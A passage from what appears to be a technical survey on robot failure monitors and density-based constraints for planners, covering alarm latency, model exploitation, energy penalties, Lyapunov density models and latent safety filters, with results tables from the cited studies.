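In the surgical tests, the wrist-camera monitor detected 306 of the 320 failures. When Huang and colleagues replayed those runs at their recorded speed, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, including computing time. The average delay was 0.07 seconds for blood, 0.44 for a dropped needle, 1.77 for an insecure grip on the needle, and 3.44 for a needle that started in an unfamiliar place. On failures that both monitors detected, logpZO took about half a second longer with the same camera.

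Whether a second is fast enough depends on the failure. An alarm 0.44 seconds after a needle drops can't prevent the drop, but it can stop the robot's next movement. An insecure grip leaves more time to respond, since the needle may not have fallen yet.

The other studies mostly measure time from the start of the run. FIPER's alarms came 30% of the way through the maximum duration on average, compared with 35% for logpZO and 42% for STAC. RND alone was faster, at 18%, but it flagged many successful runs. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, RND's alarms came 2% of the way through, so early that they mostly reflected the unfamiliar block, and its balanced accuracy was 0.55.

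For Hide-and-Seek, Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy with a penalty for late alarms. If they define it as Römer and colleagues do, with half credit for a detection halfway through the run, the published figures imply that alarms came between a third and half of the way through OpenVLA's runs on unseen tasks, and about a fifth of the way through runs on the unseen kitchen tasks. Park and colleagues had a language model mark when each simulated failure began, and the alarms came close to those times.

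In Xu and colleagues' simulated tests, STAC usually raised the alarm after a successful run would have finished. Computing its score took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, because STAC has to sample so many chunks. STAC did better in Agia's own tests. When a real robot pushed a chair into position, STAC detected 8 of 10 failures after 9.8 seconds on average, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. GPT-4o, judging from video, detected 9 after 12.9 seconds with no false alarms.

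Vision-language models are even slower to detect sudden failures. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer a query, and a smaller model in Park and colleagues' tests took 2.3 seconds per step, compared with a millisecond for Hide-and-Seek. Agia uses a vision-language model only for failures that develop slowly, such as stalling, and uses STAC for sudden ones.

These times show when an alarm sounded, but not how many failures an operator could still have prevented. Measuring that would require stopping the robot at the alarm, switching to a fallback, and counting how often this saved the task or the equipment.

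## Keeping a controller in familiar states with density constraints

A monitor raises an alarm once a robot's inputs or actions look unusual, but a planner can use a familiarity score earlier, while it is still choosing actions. The planner uses a transition model to predict where each candidate action sequence would lead, so it can reject or penalise those that lead to unfamiliar states. This is a harder test for the score because the planner compares thousands of candidates and may select exactly those that are scored incorrectly.

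### How a planner exploits its model

The planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted total reward over the next $H$ steps, where $H$ is the planning horizon. In model-predictive control, the robot carries out only the first action, and the planner then plans again from the new state. Replanning corrects small prediction errors, but the planner still favours actions whose rewards the model overestimates, a problem known as model exploitation.

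Picking the plan with the highest predicted value is enough to lead a planner into unfamiliar states. Suppose 1,000 familiar plans are each worth 2, and the model's predictions for them have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of these predictions will be about 2.3. Suppose another 1,000 plans, far from the training data, are each worth 0, and their errors are also independent and Gaussian but have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those predictions will be about 3.2, so the planner will choose a worthless plan.

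In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) compare planning to an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. They trained a network on about half a million steps of a simulated chemical reactor, then searched for valve settings that would raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The plan changed the valves abruptly. When they ran it, the reactor soon departed from the network's predictions and exceeded its pressure limit.

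A better optimiser can make model exploitation worse. On Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints, planning by gradient ascent drove the simulator into unstable states. The cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences and gradually concentrates on the best ones, exploited the model less. On Cartpole, which has only one control input, neither planner exploited the model noticeably.

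Newer systems plan with a latent world model, which predicts a compressed code (the latent state) for the camera images instead of the images. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) finds that these models can't detect the adversarial plans that standard planners produce.

### Penalising unfamiliar transitions

One remedy is to add the log density of each predicted transition to its reward. The planner then maximises

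$$\sum_t \big[r(s_t, a_t) + \alpha \log p(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much reward a unit of log density is worth. If an unusual plan has a predicted reward 5 higher than a familiar one but a total log density 3 lower, the planner chooses the unusual plan at $\alpha = 1$ and the familiar one at $\alpha = 2$. An energy can replace the negative log density, because the log partition function adds the same constant to every plan of the same length.

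Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, train such an energy by denoising. They train the network's output $E$ so that a step of $-\sigma^2 \nabla E$ moves a noisy transition back towards the clean one. The earlier paper by Boney, Di Palo and colleagues instead penalizes a denoising autoencoder's squared error. That error reflects how steep the log density is, so it can be near zero midway between two clusters of data.

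Boney and colleagues argued in the earlier paper that planning wouldn't exploit the autoencoder's errors, because the autoencoder models the gradient of the log density. This is plausible if the planner moves each transition in the direction of the autoencoder's correction. A plan midway between two clusters would then move towards one of them after a slight nudge. But in the experiments, the planners minimised the squared error, which has a minimum at the midpoint and could draw a plan there. The later paper accepts that denoising error isn't an energy.

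Both papers tested their penalties on Half-cheetah with an ensemble of transition models (PETS) that had already trained for 300 episodes:

| Planner | Penalty | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | None | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| CEM | Denoising error | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Gradient ascent | Denoising error | 12,796 ± 2,716 |
| CEM | Energy | 13,052 ± 2,814 |

Each penalty raised the return by nearly a fifth, but this gain is smaller than the spread between runs. The energy and the denoising error differ by only 85 points, so this test doesn't show that the method with the sounder theory gives better results. Neither penalty helped the trained ensembles on Cartpole, Reacher and Pusher, the three tasks with less risk of exploitation.

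The energy penalty was most useful when data were scarce. With a single transition model trained from scratch, Half-cheetah ran well after 20,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of simulated experience. Ant, a four-legged robot, walked reasonably well after about 3 minutes.

### Planning states instead of actions

Du, Lin and Mordatch (2019), in *Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, change what the planner searches over. Their energy $E(s_t, s_{t+1})$ is low for pairs of states that follow one another in the data. Given a start state and a goal $g$, the planner samples sequences of states with probability proportional to

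$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} E(s_t, s_{t+1}) - \|s_T - g\|^2\Big)$$

An inverse dynamics model then infers which action leads from each state to the next. Because the planner never searches over actions directly, it is less likely to find strange action sequences that the model mispredicts. It can still find impossible transitions that the energy function wrongly assigns low energy. Training the energy function during use counteracts this by raising the energy of planned transitions and lowering the energy of those that actually happened.

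The comparison method was a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each score is the negative distance from the goal, summed over time, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Energy, data collected beforehand | Action network, same data | Energy, trained during use | Action network, trained during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | −5.14 | −6.11 | −20.38 | −850.67 |
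| Maze | −72.07 | −65.06 | −162.97 | −949.99 |
| Two-joint arm | −19.38 | −25.54 | −29.87 | −42.37 |
| Seven-joint arm | −4,438 | −5,041 | −3,782 | −9,360 |

The large differences appear only when the models are trained during use, and model exploitation may not be the main reason. Du and colleagues also trained both models for the seven-joint arm on the previously collected data without shuffling it, to imitate the correlated experience of a working robot. The action network's score fell to −12,838, while the energy model's fell only to −5,114. Much of the energy model's advantage could therefore come from handling correlated data better. The energy model also had the true inverse dynamics in most tests, though it still scored −4,694 on the seven-joint arm with learned inverse dynamics.

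### Why planning exposes more errors than monitoring

A monitor scores only the inputs that a policy happens to produce. Suppose a score wrongly accepts one unfamiliar plan in 1,000, an excellent error rate for a monitor. If a planner compares 5,000 unfamiliar plans and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or about 99.3%. The planner will choose that plan if its predicted reward is high enough. A high AUROC on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence that a score will work as a constraint on a planner.

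Several recent systems reduce the planner's opportunities to exploit errors. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidate actions near those of an existing policy and reports that this reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. *PLUME* (2026), a system for multi-fingered robot hands, adds the likelihood of each predicted transition to the plan's score. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) runs the planner's action sequences and retrains the world model on the recorded outcomes.

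*LePlanner* (2026) trains a network to propose plans, with a density penalty that applies only to unusual actions. It fits a density to short blocks of recorded actions, given the situation, and penalises a new block only if its negative log density is above the 95th percentile of the values for recorded blocks. An ordinary log-density penalty would favour the most common of several familiar actions, even if a less common one did the task better.

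### The short-sightedness of a per-step limit

A planner that checks density only one step at a time can choose badly even if the density is perfect. For example, a robot might have two possible actions. Action 1 has a density of 0.5 but leads to a state where every action has a density of 0.01. Action 2 has a density of 0.2, and the robot can keep taking actions with that density forever. A minimum density of 0.1 allows both actions now, but after action 1 the robot can't meet that minimum at the next step.

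| | Density now | $-\log$ density now | Highest later $-\log$ density | Within the limit of 2.30 throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.61 | No |
| Action 2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 | Yes |

The column of highest later values separates the two actions correctly. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning this quantity and using it as the constraint. The name comes from control Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controller can keep a system near a chosen point. Such a function gives each state a number, and in every state at least one action keeps that number from rising.

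Write $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $E(s,a)$ for $-\log P(s,a)$, where $P$ is the density of the training data. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function $G(s,a)$ that meets two conditions:

1. For every $s$ and $a$, there is a next action $a'$ with $G(f(s,a), a') \leq G(s,a)$.
2. For every $s$ and $a$, $G(s,a) \geq E(s,a)$.

If the robot starts with $G(s_0,a_0) \leq -\log c$, the first condition guarantees that at every later step some action also has $G \leq -\log c$. The second condition guarantees that each of these actions has a density of at least $c$. The state-action pairs with $G \leq -\log c$ therefore form a control-invariant set, which means a controller that starts inside it can always stay there.

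Many functions meet both conditions, including very cautious ones that rule out almost everything. The least restrictive is the highest $E$ on the way, if the robot chooses its later actions to keep that value as low as possible:

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1, a_2, \dots}\; \max_{t \geq 0}\; E(s_t,a_t)$$

To compute it, start with $G = E$ and repeatedly apply the backup

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{E(s,a),\; \min_{a'} G(f(s,a),a')\Big\}$$

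In the example, action 1 starts with a value of 0.69. After one update, its value becomes 4.61, the larger of 0.69 and the lowest value available in the next state. Action 2 stays at 1.61. A low-density region $n$ steps away takes $n$ updates to affect an action's value, much as rewards spread backwards in Q-learning.

### A trap beyond the planning horizon

Checking the density at every step of a longer plan doesn't fully solve the problem. For any finite horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a counterexample in which planning with a density limit fails even though the planner knows the dynamics and the density exactly.

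For a horizon of three steps, the robot moves along a line of whole numbers, starting at 0. Each action is added to its position and is also its reward, so moving right pays. The data contain these actions:

| Position | Actions in the data | Density of each |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 1/8 |
| −2 and −1 | −1 | 1/8 |
| 0 | −1 and +1 | 1/8 |
| 1 and 2 | +1 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, …, 99 | 1/800 |

With a density limit of 1/8, the planner can choose three moves to the right from position 0, since each has a density of exactly 1/8. After the robot makes the first move, any plan that continues right from position 1 includes an action at position 3, where every action has a density below the limit. But moving right is the only familiar action at position 1, so the robot can no longer turn back without leaving the data.

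A planner with a four-step horizon would avoid this trap, but not a similar one a step further away. Kang and colleagues note that planners usually plan only 10 or 20 steps ahead, because longer plans require more computation and accumulate prediction errors.

From the start, a Lyapunov density model rules out the trap. Moving right from 0 has a $G$ of $\log 800$, or 6.68, while moving left has a $G$ of $\log 8$, or 2.08, which equals the limit. The robot goes to −3 and stays there, so it avoids low density forever but earns a total reward of −3.

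### Learning the constraint and bounding its errors

In practice, an engineer has neither the true density nor the true dynamics. Kang and colleagues fit a flow to the recorded states and actions to estimate $E$. They then train one network to output $G$ and a second to choose the action with the lowest $G$. They use the recorded next states in place of $f$.

The second network can exploit errors in $G$, just as a planner exploits errors in a transition model. If $G$ is wrongly low for an unfamiliar action, the network will choose that action, and the backup will spread the error to earlier states. Kang and colleagues counter this by adding a training term that raises $G$ on actions drawn at random or from the second network.

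Their error bound uses a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, which multiplies the second term of the backup. After $K$ rounds of fitting, the average error over the training data satisfies

$$\|\hat G_K - \hat G^\star\|_P \leq \frac{R\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^K \|E - \hat G^\star\|_\infty$$

Here $\hat G_K$ is the learned function, $\hat G^\star$ is the exact solution of the discounted backup with the learned density, and $\epsilon$ is the largest average fitting error in any round. The last term is the error left over from starting at $E$, and it shrinks with more rounds.

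Kang and colleagues define the recoverability factor $R$ as the largest factor by which density can rise between the start of a trajectory and any later point. However, the step of their proof that introduces $R$ requires the largest factor by which density can fall. In the earlier example, an error of 1 at a pair with probability 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the average error. If a pair with probability 0.5 leads there, the backup can copy the error to that pair, where it adds 0.5. This contribution is fifty times as large because density falls by a factor of fifty from the first pair to the second.

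Discounting also weakens the guarantee over time. Even without any fitting or density errors, an action with $\hat G \leq -\log c$ guarantees only that some later actions satisfy $\log P(s_t,a_t) \geq \gamma^{-t} \log c$. With $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the guaranteed density falls quickly:

| Steps after the action | Guaranteed density |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.002 |
| 200 | about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ |
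| 500 | about $10^{-152}$ |

The robot replans at every step, which renews the guarantee if an action within the limit is still available. Without discounting, the guarantee doesn't weaken with time, but the proof needs a further assumption, for example that the system eventually settles where $G$ and $E$ are nearly equal.

The guarantee also assumes that the density model is accurate at every state and action. Flows trained on photographs don't meet this standard, since they assign higher densities to images of house numbers than to the training photographs. The next experiments use easier tasks, in which the state and action together have at most 15 dimensions.

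### Results on hopping, landing and blood glucose

Kang and colleagues tested the constraint on three simulated tasks: making a one-legged robot hop to a target position, landing a spacecraft on a chosen pad, and giving insulin to keep a patient's blood glucose near a set level. The datasets contained 1 million to 8.5 million transitions. They compared the constraint with limiting the density itself, limiting the variance of five transition models' predictions, and using no constraint.

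With the best threshold for each method, the Lyapunov density model had the highest median reward over five random seeds on all three tasks. It also led when rewards were summed over a range of thresholds, so the result doesn't depend on one well-chosen threshold. Planning without a constraint rarely succeeded.

Whether a run stayed in-distribution is hard to measure directly, so the experiments used the failure rate as a substitute. A run failed if, for instance, the hopper fell over or the patient's glucose became dangerously high or low. Most of the data came from states without failure, so a run that failed had usually left the data distribution.

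Two choices in the set-up may have favoured the new method. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers labelled states where a run ended early as low-density before training $G$. This gave the constraint some information about failure that didn't come from the density model, and the paper doesn't mention giving the same information to the plain density limit. All the planners also looked only one step ahead, the horizon at which a per-step limit is most short-sighted. The experiments don't show how much of the advantage would remain with a horizon of 10 or 20 steps.

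*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of function to filter imagined trajectories when an agent trained on recorded data has to adapt during use.

### Safety filters in a latent space

A latent safety filter applies similar reasoning to robots with cameras. It lets any task policy choose an action, uses a latent world model to predict the result, and switches to a fallback policy if the result could lead to a failure. A classifier $\ell(z)$ gives negative values to latent states $z$ that count as failures. Leaving out discounting, the filter learns the value

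$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent state. This is the backup for $G$ with the signs reversed. A negative $V$ means that the robot will fail whatever it does.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, point out that the world model can predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action. In their example, a simulated car heads for an obstacle that it never hit in training. The world model predicts that the car will suddenly appear somewhere safe. A density over predicted latent states won't catch this error, because the predicted state is familiar and the problem is in the transition to it.

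Their filter, UNISafe, therefore also treats a transition as a failure if the world model is too uncertain about it. They train several networks to predict a Gaussian distribution over the next latent state, then subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of their mixture. The difference is zero if the networks all predict the same distribution, however noisy, and large if each confidently predicts a different outcome. This score ignores what actually happens next, which is a drawback for monitoring but not for comparing imagined actions, since a planner doesn't have that information anyway.

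Seo and colleagues set the uncertainty limit using conformal calibration on whole runs. This guarantees that, in most new runs from the same distribution, at most a chosen share of steps will exceed the limit. Like other conformal guarantees, this one doesn't cover missed failures.

They first tested the idea on the car, with a region to avoid that never appeared in training. The table shows how well the learned value $V$ classified states under four uncertainty scores:

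| Score used to limit uncertainty | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow density of the latent state | 99% | 56% | 0.77 |
| Flow density of latent state and action | 98% | 87% | 0.92 |
| Total variance of the predictions | 88% | 97% | 0.93 |
| Ensemble divergence (UNISafe) | 93% | 95% | 0.94 |

Including the action made the density score almost as good as the ensemble. The difference was larger on a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top one on the stack. Each method ran from 1,000 random starting conditions:

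| Filter | Success | Failure | Time ran out | Task policy overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Learned from successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and flow density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| Known failures and total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Known failures and ensemble divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

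Adding the density limit to the filter for known failures prevented some failures, but more runs ended without finishing, so the success rate fell slightly. The ensemble divergence reduced failures further and raised the success rate. Seo and colleagues say their filter had the lowest failure rate, although the rate in the table is 2 points lower for the version with total variance, which ran out of time in more than a quarter of runs.

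The filter trained only on successful runs is closest to a pure familiarity constraint, because its training data contains no failures. It still failed in 28% of runs, so examples of failure evidently help even when a method can detect unfamiliar transitions.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be inaccurate even for familiar transitions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this by comparing each prediction with the latent state the robot then observes. Large recent errors widen the range of states the filter treats as possible, and the filter acts on the least safe state in that range.

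The filter also depends on what the latent state contains. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that a filter can produce unsafe behavior if the latent state omits something needed to recognise a failure. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes how a filter can also be too cautious. If a safe and an unsafe state share the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, so it can only avoid the unsafe one by avoiding the safe one too.

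Learned sets are also only approximately invariant. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) tested two learned safe sets for robot control by sampling states and searching for a way to stay inside the set from each one. The search failed for almost 1% of the states. A Lyapunov density model trained on data could have similar gaps, because the theorem applies only if $G$ meets both conditions exactly.

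### What staying familiar costs

Constraining a controller to stay near its data also limits its ability to discover better behavior. With the denoising penalty, Boney and colleagues found that performance stopped improving after about ten episodes and never reached the level that PETS reached after 300. They attribute this at least partly to a lack of exploration. With the energy penalty, the controller also learned quickly at first on Half-cheetah, but PETS eventually did better.

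How a density constraint affects performance depends on how strict it is. In Kang and colleagues' hopper task, the robot fell over with the loosest threshold, reached the target with a middle one, and stood still with the strictest, which was familiar and safe but didn't complete the task. The right setting also varies between tasks. The weight on the denoising penalty ranged from 0.001 for Cartpole to 2 for Half-cheetah, partly because the rewards have different scales.

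Interventions can disrupt a task even when they are justified. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) object that most latent filters switch abruptly between the task policy and the fallback. They want to change the task policy's action only as much as safety requires. They show that the values current filters learn don't suit this, partly because the filters train only on the fallback policy's actions, which makes the values inaccurate for the task policy's actions.

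Better data can make the constraint less restrictive. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple system that spirals away from its centre unless a controller pushes it back. When the data came from random actions centred on zero, the most common actions were too weak to stop the spiral, so the system could stay at high density only in a very small region near the centre. When the data came from a noisy controller that stabilised the system, most of the high-density region remained usable, because the data already included actions that kept the system there.
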